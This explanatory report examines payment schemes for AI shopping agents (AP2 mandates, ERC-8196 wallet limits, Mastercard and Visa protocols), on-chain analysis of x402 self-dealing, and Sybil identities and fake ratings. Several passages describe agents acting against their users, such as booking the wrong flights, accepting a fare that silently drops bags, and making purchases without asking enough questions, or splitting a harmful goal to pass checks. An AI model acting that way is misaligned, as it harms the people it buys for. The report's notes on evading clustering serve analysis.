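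The main parts of Mastercard's scheme are Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent. Agent Pay gives a registered agent a token in place of the card number, so the merchant and the bank can see that an agent made the purchase. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, records what the customer allowed. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* describes it as a tamper-resistant log that links identity, intent and action and is compatible with AP2. A merchant can use it to decide whether to ask the customer for further confirmation. Mastercard and Google have given this specification to the FIDO Alliance as well.

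Mastercard also bars AI companies from charging a fee or collecting data, and it monitors each assistant's fraud, approval rate and complaints, according to iProUP's report on a presentation in Miami, *Mastercard presentó su plan para los pagos con agentes de IA* (2026). It bans virtual card numbers (substitutes generated for online purchases) because they hide the identity behind the transaction. An agent using such a number could look like an ordinary customer, and a merchant that doesn't know it is dealing with an agent has no reason to ask for a mandate.

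Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025 and developed with Cloudflare, uses signatures to distinguish known agents from malicious bots, according to Money.bg's *Visa и Mastercard изграждат платежна инфраструктура*. A merchant that recognises an agent still has to find out what the customer allowed it to buy. In April 2026, Visa introduced a framework for purchases that software makes according to criteria set in advance. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) discusses the framework from a lawyer's perspective.

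Realtid's *Betaljättarnas drag* reports that Visa and Mastercard are planning a common framework with Ant International, under which an agent registered with one of them would not need to register again with the others. Each network would keep its own approval and risk checks. When the companies announced the plan in September 2026, they had not published a timetable or technical specification, or explained how they would handle mistaken purchases.

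Use is still small. Visa reported hundreds of agent-initiated transactions by December 2025. In November 2026 it opened its testing programme to merchants and their payment companies, with more than 140 participants. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Mastercard's chief executive told investors agentic commerce was in its "early days" and that volumes were rising every week but not yet significant. A Mastercard executive said in September that consumers were "definitely stopping at the recommendations" (PYMNTS's *Mastercard*, 2026). None of these figures measures how often a mandate has stopped a purchase or settled a dispute.

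### Limits that the wallet enforces

AP2 depends on merchants and payment companies to refuse a bad purchase. A contract wallet can refuse it without their help. ERC-8196, a proposed standard published by Ethereum, defines a common format for such spending policies. The owner registers a policy that names the agent and sets:

- permitted actions, such as "transfer" or "swap"
- contracts that the agent may or may not call
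- a maximum value per transaction and, optionally, per day
- a start and an end date
- a limit on the agent's risk score

The agent signs each request together with a hash of the policy, and the wallet carries out the request only if it complies with the policy. The wallet also keeps a log in which every entry contains a hash of the previous one, so that later changes are detectable. The agent must appear in the ERC-8004 registry described earlier, and its risk score must not exceed a set limit. Lower scores mean lower risk, but the limit is misleadingly named "minVerificationScore", and a developer who treated it as a minimum would let in only the riskier agents.

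These limits fit a payment in ether better than the importer's payment in USDC. The proposal measures value in wei, the smallest unit of ether. A USDC payment moves no ether, and the dollar amount is inside the instruction to the USDC contract. A wallet that compared only the ether value with the limit would let through both a $3 payment and a $30,000 payment. The list of contracts has a similar gap, because the wallet calls the USDC contract and the publisher's address is also inside the instruction. A careful developer could make the wallet decode the instruction, but the proposal doesn't specify how to do this or how to match the word "transfer" with what the instruction does, and Bybit's signers approved a function with that name.

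The policy has no field for an item or a purpose, but the publisher doesn't have to check anything, because a payment that breaks the policy never reaches it.

### Several parties check one action

Another approach is to collect evidence about the action from parties other than the agent. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) compares this to prescribing a controlled drug, which requires a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a separate source. Under this system, an agent can plan freely but can't carry out designated actions itself.

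In one example, an agent tells a central hub that it intends to release new software. The hub replies with a random identifier and a list of required checks. The testing service, the code review system and the security scanner each sign their results together with the identifier and an expiry time. The agent brings the signed results to the hub, which applies a fixed rule. The rule requires that the tests passed and cover at least 80 percent of the code, that two people approved the code, that no review comments are unresolved, and that the scan found no serious vulnerabilities. If the results meet the rule, the hub releases the software or gives the agent a token for that one action.

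The identifier stops the agent from reusing last week's test results, and the agent can't forge new ones without the other parties' keys. In a coffee purchase, the importer's finance system might confirm that $17 of today's budget is left, and a register might confirm that the publisher is entitled to sell the file. But contacting several services for a three-dollar purchase makes little sense, and Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the overhead may be disproportionate for routine operations. The published version is a proof of concept with examples from software and medicine, not payments.

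It also leaves the central problem in the shirt example unsolved, because the "intent" in this system is the agent's own declaration. If the agent declares that it wants to buy a shirt, the other parties can confirm the price and stock, but none of them heard the user say "do not buy it". Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that "intent-matching is not assured" and that an agent could split a harmful goal into steps that each pass the checks.

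| | AP2 v0.2 | ERC-8196 | Salfeld-Nebgen's hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who refuses | Merchant or payment company | The wallet's contract | The hub |
| Recipient | Listed merchants | Listed contracts | Whatever a checking party can confirm |
| Item | Listed product numbers | No limit | Whatever a checking party can confirm |
| Amount | Per payment and in total | Per transaction and per day, in wei | Whatever a checking party can confirm |
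| User's reason for the purchase | No field | No field | Only what the agent declares |

### Within every limit and still wrong

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) gives an example in which the agent stays within every limit. A family asks an agent to plan a holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Every merchant delivers what the agent ordered.

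Suppose the family had used AP2, and the flights cost $2,900 and the hotel $1,900. The mandates might look like this:

| What the family wanted | Limit in the mandate | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend no more than $5,000 | Budget of $5,000 | Spent $4,800 | Passed |
| Use companies they know | One airline and one hotel chain | Used those two | Passed |
| Have it booked by Friday | Payment date no later than Friday | Paid on Wednesday | Passed |
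| Travel on the holiday weekend | None | Booked the following weekend | Not checked |
| Stay near the beach | None | Booked a hotel 40 minutes away | Not checked |
| Take checked bags | None | Accepted a fare without them | Not checked |

AP2's payment date is the date the money moves, so it can't stand in for the travel date. The family could have avoided all three mistakes by listing exact flights and rooms, but then they would have planned the holiday themselves. AP2's documentation gives an example with the same difficulty, in which a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for at most $1,000. The existing limits cover the budget and the quantity, but they cover "close to the main stage" only if someone lists every acceptable seat.

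Developers can add new kinds of limit, but they have to define a name, a format and a way to check each one with ordinary code. A travel date would be easy to check if the airline's signed order includes it in a standard field. Distance from the beach is harder, because someone has to supply the hotel's location and decide where the beach begins. There is no obvious way to check "good value". AP2 also requires merchants and payment companies to treat a limit they don't recognise as a failed check, so every one of them has to implement the new limit. A shop that hasn't done so may reject a detailed mandate when it would have accepted a vague one.

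The trade-off can be stated precisely. Let c₁, …, cₙ be the limits in a mandate, where cᵢ(x) = 1 if purchase x satisfies limit i. The mandate permits the set

P = {x : c₁(x) = c₂(x) = … = cₙ(x) = 1}

Let W be the set of purchases the user would be happy with, and P the set the mandate allows. The bad holiday is in P but not in W. Adding a limit can only make P smaller, so it may remove bad holidays but cannot add good ones. If the family insists on refundable flights and only nonrefundable seats are left on the right weekend, the mandate blocks a trip they would have liked. AP2 guarantees that purchases stay inside P, which caps the family's loss, but here the cap is the price of the whole holiday.

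The instruction may have left out part of W. The family may not have mentioned bags because every fare they had bought before included them. A benchmark Visa published in late 2026 tests how well AI models discover such unstated requirements. In one task, a customer wants a television and mentions a relative's recommendation, but the model has to find out the budget, the video format and the need for gaming features. If nothing suits the customer, the model should buy nothing.

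Visa tested 22 models on 15 shopping tasks, with three attempts at each, for a total of 990 runs. The models failed 42.8 percent of the runs, and 54 percent of those failures, or about 23 percent of all runs, still ended in a purchase. Some of the products bought may have been suitable, because Visa also counts a purchase as a failure if the model didn't ask enough questions to justify it. The best model passed 82.2 percent of its runs and the worst 28.9 percent. Models passed all three attempts at a task only 34.2 percent of the time, so one good purchase is weak evidence that the next will be good.

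Visa sells services for agent payments, and the customers in the benchmark were simulated. The benchmark doesn't yet cover checkout or payment, so it doesn't test mandates. But a mandate drafted from the television customer's opening request would have set no limit on the missing features, so the wrong television would have passed.

### How much of the instruction to record

Wagman wants mandates to include the user's priorities, acceptable trade-offs and conditions under which the agent should check with the user, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That condition suits a mandate well because software can check it if airlines label their fares. Luitel also wants the provider to keep the original request with the approved limits, so that an investigator can compare them. AP2's mandates have no field for the user's own words.

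The records would be useful even if no merchant checked them at the time of sale. A Mondaq article by lawyers describes a consumer who asks for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair within budget that she would never have chosen. The agent may have misread her, a criminal may have hijacked it, or a criminal's agent may have impersonated it. The order the merchant receives could look the same in all three cases. The original instruction, the mandate and the agent's log could help distinguish these cases, if the companies kept these records in a form a court can authenticate.

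One objection is that users may stop reading what they approve. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase, and Wagman calls such an agent "a faster checkout button". Realtid describes an app in China that can order an iced coffee from Starbucks at ten o'clock every day, though the user still has to approve each payment. After a few weeks, many people would presumably approve the coffee without reading the screen, much as Bybit's signers approved a routine transfer. Asking once for a detailed mandate means fewer requests but longer ones. A family that skims and signs a list of 20 conditions has approved all 20, including any that the agent got wrong. Asking only about unusual or expensive purchases seems the best compromise, though someone has to define "unusual" in advance.

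Detailed instructions also reveal things that a buyer would rather keep private. If the airline's agent knew that the family could spend $5,000, it would have little reason to offer a lower price. AP2 addresses this by splitting the mandate in two, so that the merchant sees the permitted items and the payment companies see the budget. This protection is weaker if the merchant processes its own payments, because it then handles both mandates. The family's agent can also hide entries in a list of permitted shops. Hiding an entry can't give the agent more freedom, because the list names only what the family allows. ERC-8196 offers less privacy, since anyone with a policy's hash can ask the wallet for the maximum value per transaction. EMVCo's shared layer would create a different risk by collecting many consumers' instructions in services that several companies can query.

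If the mandate contained only a hash of the original wording, the wording could stay private until there was a dispute. AP2 already uses selective disclosure to hide other details, so adding this would be technically simple. Someone would still have to keep the text, usually the agent's provider.

Reliance on the provider is the hardest problem to remove. AP2 allows two ways to sign for the user. In one, a bank or another issuer gives the user a digital credential, and a wallet that the issuer vouches for displays and signs the mandate. In the other, the agent's provider displays the mandate in its own app and signs it with its own key. The second method is simpler because the user needs no credential in advance, and the sample mandates in AP2's documentation carry a provider's key. But with this method, the "user's signature" is the provider's statement that the user agreed. If the provider's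 model misread the request, the provider has an interest in the outcome and may hold the only copy of the conversation.

A credential from the user's bank would give the merchant evidence of consent that doesn't come from the provider. But the agent would still draft the mandate that the bank's app displays. If the draft omits the condition about refundable flights and the family doesn't notice, they have still approved it, and only the provider's copy of the conversation can show that they asked for something else.

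## What do wallet addresses and payment records reveal?

A publisher that suspects a new customer is a reseller it has banned can look up every payment the customer's address has made or received, because the blockchain is public, even though it can't read the customer's conversations with its agent. Analysts use records of these payments to group addresses that seem to belong together into a cluster, and then look for the name of whoever is behind it.

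### How analysts group addresses

A new address holds no money, so somebody has to fund it before an agent can buy anything with it. If 40 new addresses each receive exactly $50 from the same sender, the sender probably had a common plan for them. The record shows which address sent the money, but not who can spend from the 40 new addresses, since a company paying 40 contractors would leave the same record.

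A shared funder is not evidence that two addresses are linked if the funder is an exchange, which pays thousands of unrelated customers from the same address. Mistakes also spread, because software that links address A to B and B to C puts all three in one cluster. If an analyst has correctly found one group of 300 addresses and another of 200, a single false link between them merges the groups and creates 60,000 false pairs. Ling and colleagues therefore accept a common funder as a link only if it is "bespoke", meaning it sends money almost exclusively to one group of payers and the seller they pay. They stop tracing at exchanges and other busy addresses.

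Timing can strengthen a link between addresses. Three addresses on Base that had together made about 27 million payments all stopped within the same two seconds, which strongly suggests common control. A shared starting date is weaker evidence, because a public event can attract unrelated people on the same day. In October 2025, daily x402 payments jumped by about 1.46 million when PING launched, a token people could get by paying through x402.

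Analysts also follow the money after the sale. If the proceeds go from the seller's address to the address that funded the buyers, the money has travelled in a circle, and the buyers and seller as a group are no poorer. This conclusion assumes that the funding address holds only one party's money, which isn't true if the address belongs to a company that pools its customers' deposits.

Some groups of addresses share a visible pattern, such as the same last few characters. Each character can take 16 values, so a random address has a 1 in 65,536 chance of ending in four particular characters. Among the 491,587 paying addresses that Ling and colleagues studied, chance would produce seven or eight with any given four-character ending. If 200 shared the same ending, somebody must have generated keys until enough suitable addresses came up. A computer can do this quickly, so a rival could imitate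 the pattern to appear to be part of the group.

### How a cluster gets a name

Grouping doesn't identify a person or company. The name has to come from outside the payment record, and it depends on somebody's statement:

| Source of the name | What it establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Address on a website | The site displayed this address | The site's owner can use the address's key, and no intruder changed the page |
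| Service catalogue | A seller listed this address under a web domain | The listing is truthful, and the rest of the cluster belongs with the address |
| ERC-8004 registry | The agent's owner named this payment address | Other evidence shows who the owner is |
| Exchange's customer record | A customer's account received or sent the money | The identity check was sound, and the customer acted for itself |

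Ling and colleagues call the largest cluster lnpay because Coinbase's catalogue lists its receiving address under lnpay's domains. The listing covers only that address, but they extend the name to the 337 wallets that pay it. If they had grouped the wallets wrongly, they would be attributing other parties' payments to lnpay.

Xiong and colleagues instead attribute x402 payments to registered agents using the payment address in each agent's registry entry. This works best if each agent has its own address. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, sampled 746 registered agents and found only 605 distinct wallets. They used the owner's address where the registry gave no separate wallet. When agents share a wallet, the registry alone isn't enough to attribute a payment to one of them.

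An exchange can often supply a legal name, because it usually gives each customer a separate deposit address and has to check the customer's identity. If a seller's receipts go to such an address, a court order may produce the account holder's name. But anyone can send money to a deposit address, so the account may belong to someone the seller was paying, such as its hosting company. Similarly, a customer who withdraws money from an exchange to a new address may be paying someone else. An investigator would want several transfers in both directions, or login records that point to the same person.

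The three addresses that stopped together had received their first money from wallets belonging to the exchanges Binance and Gate, which presumably know whose accounts the money came from. Ling and colleagues did not try to identify anyone behind an anonymous address.

### Signals that agents weaken

Analysts developed many of their methods to detect fake trading on cryptocurrency exchanges and in markets for digital collectibles, where a cheat behaves differently from an ordinary human customer. Ling and colleagues point out that a genuine agent can behave much like a cheat.

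| Signal | Why it used to arouse suspicion | Innocent explanation for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent payments day and night | People sleep | Software runs without a break |
| Thousands of identical small amounts | A script probably chose them | A data service charges a fixed $0.001 per request |
| One funder for many addresses | One trader probably controls them all | A wallet company tops up its customers' agents from its treasury |
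| Unusual prices | Colluding traders can choose any price | An x402 payment is a plain transfer, with no order book for comparison |

They conclude that the best remaining test is whether the money reaches somebody outside the payer's control.

### A wallet company and a self-dealer

Suppose a treasury address, T, funds three wallets that all buy from a seller's address, H. T might belong to a wallet company, the three wallets to the agents of three coffee importers, and H to the publisher. Or a single operator might control all five addresses and be trying to make its service look popular.

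| Day | Transfer | With the wallet company | With the self-dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | T sends $50 to each wallet | The company tops up its customers' agents | The operator funds its own wallets |
| Tuesday | Each wallet pays H $40, one cent at a time | Three importers buy data | The operator pays itself |
| Wednesday | H sends $120 onwards | The money goes to the publisher's account at an exchange | The money goes back to T |

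On Tuesday night the two records look the same, with 12,000 payments, one funder and one seller. They differ only on Wednesday, when an analyst can calculate the share of the money that returns:

r = amount H sends back to the funder ÷ amount H received from the funded wallets

The value of r is 0 ÷ 120 = 0 for the publisher and 120 ÷ 120 = 1 for the self-dealer. The self-dealer has recorded 12,000 sales and still has its original $150, with $120 in T and $10 in each wallet, so it can start again on Thursday.

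Ling and colleagues argue that no legitimate x402 payment needs the return transfer, because a facilitator never sends the seller's money back to whoever funded the buyers. That is true of the payment itself, but the seller can choose where to keep its money. If the publisher and the importers used the same wallet company, and the company pooled all deposits in T, the publisher's real revenue would also go back to T.

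The self-dealer could also avoid detection by sending the $120 to an exchange and withdrawing it to a new treasury address. The analyst could then trace the money only as far as the exchange.

### Nine months of x402 payments

Ling and colleagues applied the test to x402 payments on Base over 280 days, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. Nothing on a transaction marks it as x402, so they needed a rule for which transfers to count.

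Every x402 payment on Base produces the "AuthorizationUsed" event, but so do payments by other applications. Counting every such event gives 140,274,969 payments worth $772 million, while counting every USDC transfer sent by the addresses that relay x402 payments gives $42.3 billion, because those addresses also handle a lot of unrelated transfers. The study therefore counts a transfer only if it has the event and came through one of 129 relayer addresses belonging to 30 known facilitators. Two separately maintained lists agree on 29 of the 30. This rule gives 136,708,672 payments, or settlements, worth $44,121,384, but it misses payments through any facilitator on neither list.

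Jin and colleagues used a similar rule with a list of 21 facilitators. Over 30 days they counted 11.64 million payments worth $639,049, from 16,892 buyer addresses to 84,314 seller addresses, and took this as a sign of a market in small, repeated purchases. But they didn't group the addresses, so their figures can't show how many separate buyers and sellers there were.

Ling and colleagues grouped the addresses and sorted every payment into three tiers:

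| Tier | What the record shows | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | An address pays itself, or no money leaves the cluster | 21.20% | $23,862,638 | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and payee are in one linked cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7,423,344 | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The payee is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer has no known cluster | 15.02% | $12,835,402 | 29.09% |

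Most of the fictitious payments come from the three addresses that stopped together, which paid themselves 27,089,029 times in November 2025. Calling these payments fictitious doesn't require guessing who owns the addresses, although two people could share one address and trade through it. The rest of the tier is mainly four clusters whose receiving addresses moved about $779,000 and sent none of it outside.

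A closed cluster moves to the internal tier if even one cent leaves it, which is why the lnpay cluster is there. Its 337 wallets each started with $40 or $50 and together made 31,551,433 payments to one address. That address received $415,765 and returned $408,848 to the wallets' funder, so r is about 0.98. In the cluster named after t54, another service in the catalogue, only 0.9 percent of 29.5 million payments went to anyone outside the cluster.

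Such payments cost their makers very little, because the facilitator pays the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate the fees for the entire count at $355,583, while a second estimate, based on more detailed samples, is $142,996. Public rankings order services by number of transactions, which gives a reason to make the payments. The daily count fell sharply when Coinbase, the largest facilitator, began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026. Some large clusters wound down at about the same time, so the fee may not have been the only cause.

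Grouping payer addresses into clusters makes the market appear narrower. It takes the 112 busiest addresses to account for more than half of the payments, but only the three busiest clusters.

### Does a cluster have one owner?

Ling and colleagues often call their clusters "operators", and at one point describe most of the count as operators making payments between their own addresses. But when they formally define a cluster, they don't claim that it has a single controller.

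The lnpay cluster shows why the caution is necessary. The company advertises a payment gateway, and the study cites its product page as an example of a custodial wallet provider. Its 337 wallets could serve customers who pay lnpay by card for data requests, which lnpay then records through x402. The blockchain would show money circulating inside one cluster even though real customers had bought something. Ling and colleagues compare such payments to a card processor's internal ledger entries, which nobody counts as merchant sales. The payments therefore aren't evidence of independent trade or of a lack of customers.

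The four closed clusters could also have customers who pay elsewhere. Their blockchain payments can fairly be called "fictitious", but the business behind them may be real.

Ling and colleagues also checked how much their result depends on common funding alone. The three largest internal clusters have at least one other independent signal, such as returned money. If every remaining internal payment were independent, the fictitious and internal tiers would still make up 72.38 percent of payments, down from 84.98 percent in the main result. Removing the lnpay cluster from the main result lowers the combined share to 61.90 percent.

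### Between $187,861 and $20.3 million

The study's upper limit for independent activity is the total minus the fictitious tier:

$44,121,384 − $23,862,638 = $20,258,746

This limit includes the internal tier because its payments might come from real customers. Without that tier, the limit drops to $12,835,402, the amount in the unattributed tier.

The lower figure, $187,861, is the part of the unattributed money that reached an address in Coinbase's catalogue. The other $12.6 million or so went to addresses that the study couldn't identify. They might belong to private data services, to people moving money between their own wallets, or to sellers who fund fake customers through an exchange. The blockchain doesn't record whether anybody delivered a file, so we can't tell from transfers alone which explanation is right.

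The true value could be below even the lower figure, because a catalogue seller may have bought from itself through an address that the analysts failed to link to it. Ling and colleagues concede that a missing link doesn't prove that two parties are unrelated.

They also looked for daily rhythms among payers with at least 50 payments. If the payment rate at hour h is roughly

m × (1 + A cos(2π(h − h₀)/24))

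then m is the average rate, h₀ is the busiest hour, and A measures how strongly activity rises and falls during the day. The median A was 0.79 for customers of advertised services outside the clusters, 0.12 for the internal clusters and 0.08 for the fictitious payers. If one picks an advertised service's customer and a fictitious payer at random, the customer has the stronger rhythm about 85 percent of the time.

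But a daily rhythm is mainly a sign of human activity. If the importer's agent bought a price update every ten minutes, day and night, its A would be close to zero. The measure would be least useful for the independent agents that x402 is supposed to serve.

### How accurate is address clustering?

Testing a cluster requires ground truth, a reliable list of who controlled which addresses. Police might obtain one by seizing a service's server. Suppose the server lists 1,000 addresses, and an analyst's cluster contains 900, of which 880 are on the list. The analyst has found 88 percent of the service's addresses, but 20 of the 900, or 2.2 percent, belong to somebody else. The analyst would miss the service's money at the other 120 addresses and could implicate strangers who own the 20 extra ones. The same method could do worse on a service that hides its addresses better.

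Ling and colleagues have no such list for x402 and give no error rate for their clusters. They cite research that tests clusters and attributions on Bitcoin, but its results would not carry over easily. A single Bitcoin payment can combine money from several addresses, and it normally has to be signed with the key for each one. That is good evidence that one party controls them all, though some privacy tools let strangers combine their payments. An ordinary account on Base pays only from its own balance, so analysts can't use this evidence and rely more on funding and timing.

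Ling and colleagues had seven annotators each read summaries of 500 payers' behaviour and label them organic, non-organic or ambiguous. The annotators' agreement was 0.651, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A majority labelled 438 payers organic or non-organic, and the researchers trained three statistical models on those labels. The models matched the labels about 80 percent of the time, averaged over the two groups. A majority vote of the models marked 87.82 percent of the 457,400 payers in the unattributed tier as behaving like manufactured traffic.

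The estimate reflects how the payers looked to annotators, not who controls them. The annotators saw only behaviour on the blockchain. If they assumed that a steady stream of identical payments must be fake, the models learned from them to reject genuine agents too. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this risk and exclude the estimate from their main totals.

### United States v. Sterlingov

American courts have considered the accuracy of clustering in the case of Roman Sterlingov, who ran Bitcoin Fog. Bitcoin Fog was a mixer, a service that pools customers' bitcoin so that outsiders can't easily match deposits with withdrawals. The U.S. Department of Justice says he laundered more than $400 million in criminal proceeds through it. The prosecution's experts used Chainalysis's tracing software, Reactor.

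A US federal judge must decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) lists four factors the judge may consider: whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer-reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, and its acceptance among specialists. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test* adds that a 2023 official note calls for an estimate of the error rate "where possible".

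Sterlingov's lawyers called Reactor "junk science" with no peer review and no known error rate. The court still admitted the evidence in 2024, noting that a person with enough time could check a particular cluster against the public blockchain with pencil and paper. *Problems with Heuristics in Crypto Tracing*, a page by a criminal defence firm, says the court found it more likely than not that Reactor was the product of reliable principles. That was the standard for letting the jury hear the evidence, but a conviction required proof beyond reasonable doubt. The jury convicted Sterlingov on all counts.

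On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the Bitcoin Fog conviction. *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* (Keely, 2026) reports that the court found the forensic evidence linking the defendant to the service sufficiently reliable. But index.vn's *Bitcoin Fog Appeal Tests DOJ Theory* reports that the appeal hearing had focused mainly on whether prosecutors had enough evidence that Bitcoin Fog operated in Washington, D.C. One conviction can't show how often clustering would link a stranger to a crime. It is even weaker support for clusters on Base, which depend on different signals.

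Checking a cluster by hand is also harder if some of the rules are secret. Reactor uses behavioural rules as well as jointly signed payments, and the government wanted to keep some details of the behavioural rules confidential. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reproduces the argument that criminals who knew what would stop Chainalysis from clustering an address could change their behaviour to avoid detection. Ling and colleagues publish their rules, so other researchers can check them, but a self-dealing operator could also read them and learn that sending one cent outside a closed cluster is enough to leave the fictitious tier.

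## How many parties stand behind many agents?

Suppose 40 unfamiliar agents ask the publisher for coffee prices on the same morning. They might work for 40 companies or for one. Clustering may help later, once the agents have made enough payments to compare, but the publisher has to decide now whether to treat them as 40 customers. Identities that look independent but have a single controller are called Sybil identities, and computer scientists have understood for more than 20 years why they are hard to rule out.

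### Douceur's argument

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur distinguishes an entity, which controls some computers, from an identity, which is all that others see of the entity. A hash of a public key, such as a wallet address, can serve as an identity. Nobody can forge it, and it stays the same across messages, but two such identities may belong to one entity.

Without a trusted agency to vouch for newcomers, the publisher can either test them itself or rely on others who have. A direct test has to require something that one party couldn't do alone. For example, the publisher could send each agent a different random number *y* and ask for values *x* and *z* such that the hash of *x*, *y* and *z* ends in a certain number of zeros. An agent can only find *x* and *z* by trial and error, but the publisher can check the answer with a single hash.

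Suppose the puzzle takes an hour on the weakest laptop that any honest customer uses, and the publisher allows an hour. A party with 1,000 times the laptop's computing power can solve 1,000 puzzles in that time and pass as 1,000 customers. In general, an attacker can present

g = attacker's resources ÷ resources of the weakest honest participant

identities. A harder puzzle doesn't help, because it excludes the honest laptop first. The tests also have to take place at the same time. If the publisher tests agents as they arrive, one laptop can pass as a new customer every hour, forever.

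Vouching has similar problems. If the publisher accepts anyone whom three existing customers vouch for, a party that gets three identities past the test can vouch for as many more as it likes. Honest customers can also be fooled if they test newcomers at different times. If 300 honest customers vouch for newcomers, an attacker with one laptop could introduce itself to three of them at a time, using a new name for each group, and the publisher would accept all 100 names.

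Douceur concludes that the attack is always possible unless all participants have nearly equal resources, they all test every identity simultaneously, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of dishonest participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic in any large system. Members of an open system therefore can't exclude Sybil identities without an authority, though not every such system is full of them. That authority may be easy to overlook. For example, a website that allows one account per internet address relies on the organisations that hand out the addresses.

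### Where the number of parties matters

Agents make the old problem cheaper to exploit. Keys cost nothing, and one language model can write 40 different introductions and answer follow-up questions in 40 different styles. How much harm this does depends on what the other side is counting:

- **Ratings.** A buyer who sees 50 good ratings assumes that 50 customers were satisfied.
- **Quotas.** If the publisher gives every agent 100 free price lookups a day, an importer with 200 agents gets 20,000.
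- **Votes.** One vote per agent lets an operator create votes. Votes weighted by tokens avoid this, since splitting a holding across addresses adds no votes.
- **Bids.** The importer asks three agents to quote for shipping and receives offers of $5,200, $5,100 and $5,000. If one carrier runs all three, nobody has competed for the business, and the carrier might have accepted $4,000.

The publisher can fix its quota problem by charging for each lookup, so that the number of agents a customer has no longer matters. Ratings and competitive bids are harder to redesign, because their value depends on the parties being independent.

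Running many agents isn't deceptive in itself. The importer might have good reason to run 200 agents, and they become Sybil identities only when someone takes them for 200 separate parties.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026, shows how far agents can outnumber their owners. Agents posted, commented, voted and earned a reputation score called karma. The site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but the security company Wiz found a misconfigured, publicly readable database that listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site didn't limit the rate of registrations, so a simple script could have created millions of agents.

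Even 17,000 may be too high as a count of people, since one person could have opened several owner accounts. The average also doesn't show whether most owners had a few dozen agents or a handful of owners had hundreds of thousands. Some of the "agents" may have been people. Gal Nagli, who led the work at Wiz, told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post.

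### 173,473 registrations

Moltbook had a list of owners, but the ERC-8004 registry records only addresses. Xiong and colleagues collected all 173,473 of its registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
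| Share of agents owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Gini coefficient of ownership | 0.733 | 0.133 | 0.708 |

Most registrations are therefore placeholders. Even the count in the third row may exceed the number of working agents, because a file can list a service that no longer responds.

On Ethereum and Base, a small share of wallets owns a large share of the agents, partly because people register agents in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, almost half the total.

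Agent ownership looks much more equal on BNB Smart Chain, but the coefficient compares wallets, not people, so an operator who used a new wallet for each agent would appear as many small owners. Two standard texts account for about 85 percent of the usable agent descriptions on that blockchain, so many of the agents may have a common origin. That origin could be a single operator, but it could equally be a popular registration tool with thousands of separate users.

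Wallet counts can also make ownership look more concentrated than it is, because other platforms besides Nookplot register agents and pass them on. Execution Market's account distributed 125 of its 194 tokens to 40 addresses, while UniAgent keeps 1,243 in a shared contract that links agents to assets. The seven platforms that Xiong and colleagues identified received 9,726 registrations, or 5.6 percent of the total, but they don't necessarily operate the agents.

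The registry has since grown. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains on 3 August, but their figure for Base is about 10,000 lower than the May figure. The two studies evidently count differently, so their figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

### Ratings with one rule

ERC-8004 also has a Reputation Registry, where any address can rate an agent. A rating is a number with up to two labels of the reviewer's choice, such as "uptime". The reviewer can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible. Anyone can reply to a rating.

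The contract's only rule against self-review rejects ratings from the agent's owner and from addresses the owner has authorised to manage the agent. The owner could get around this by creating a new address, sending it a few cents for network fees and using it to rate the agent favourably.

The registry doesn't set a scale either. Some reviewers score from 0 to 5, others score from 0 to 100, and 730 entries on Base give an agent's revenue. The contract can calculate an average, but whoever asks for it has to list the reviewers to include. The specification warns that an average of everybody's ratings is open to Sybil attacks, and predicts that other services will emerge to assess reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that these services don't exist yet, so the importer would have to work out for itself which reviewers are independent.

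Reviewers can attach proof that they paid the agent, but they rarely do. Between 98.7 and 100 percent of ratings, depending on the blockchain, came with neither a payment proof nor a reference to a task. The study also found that only 6.2 percent of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of USDC payment that x402 uses, to anyone. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid from a different address, but nothing in the registry distinguishes them from reviewers who never used the agent.

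### Reviewers with a common funder

To look for Sybil reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's address to the account that first sent it money for fees, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose trails led back to the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
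| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no rating after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

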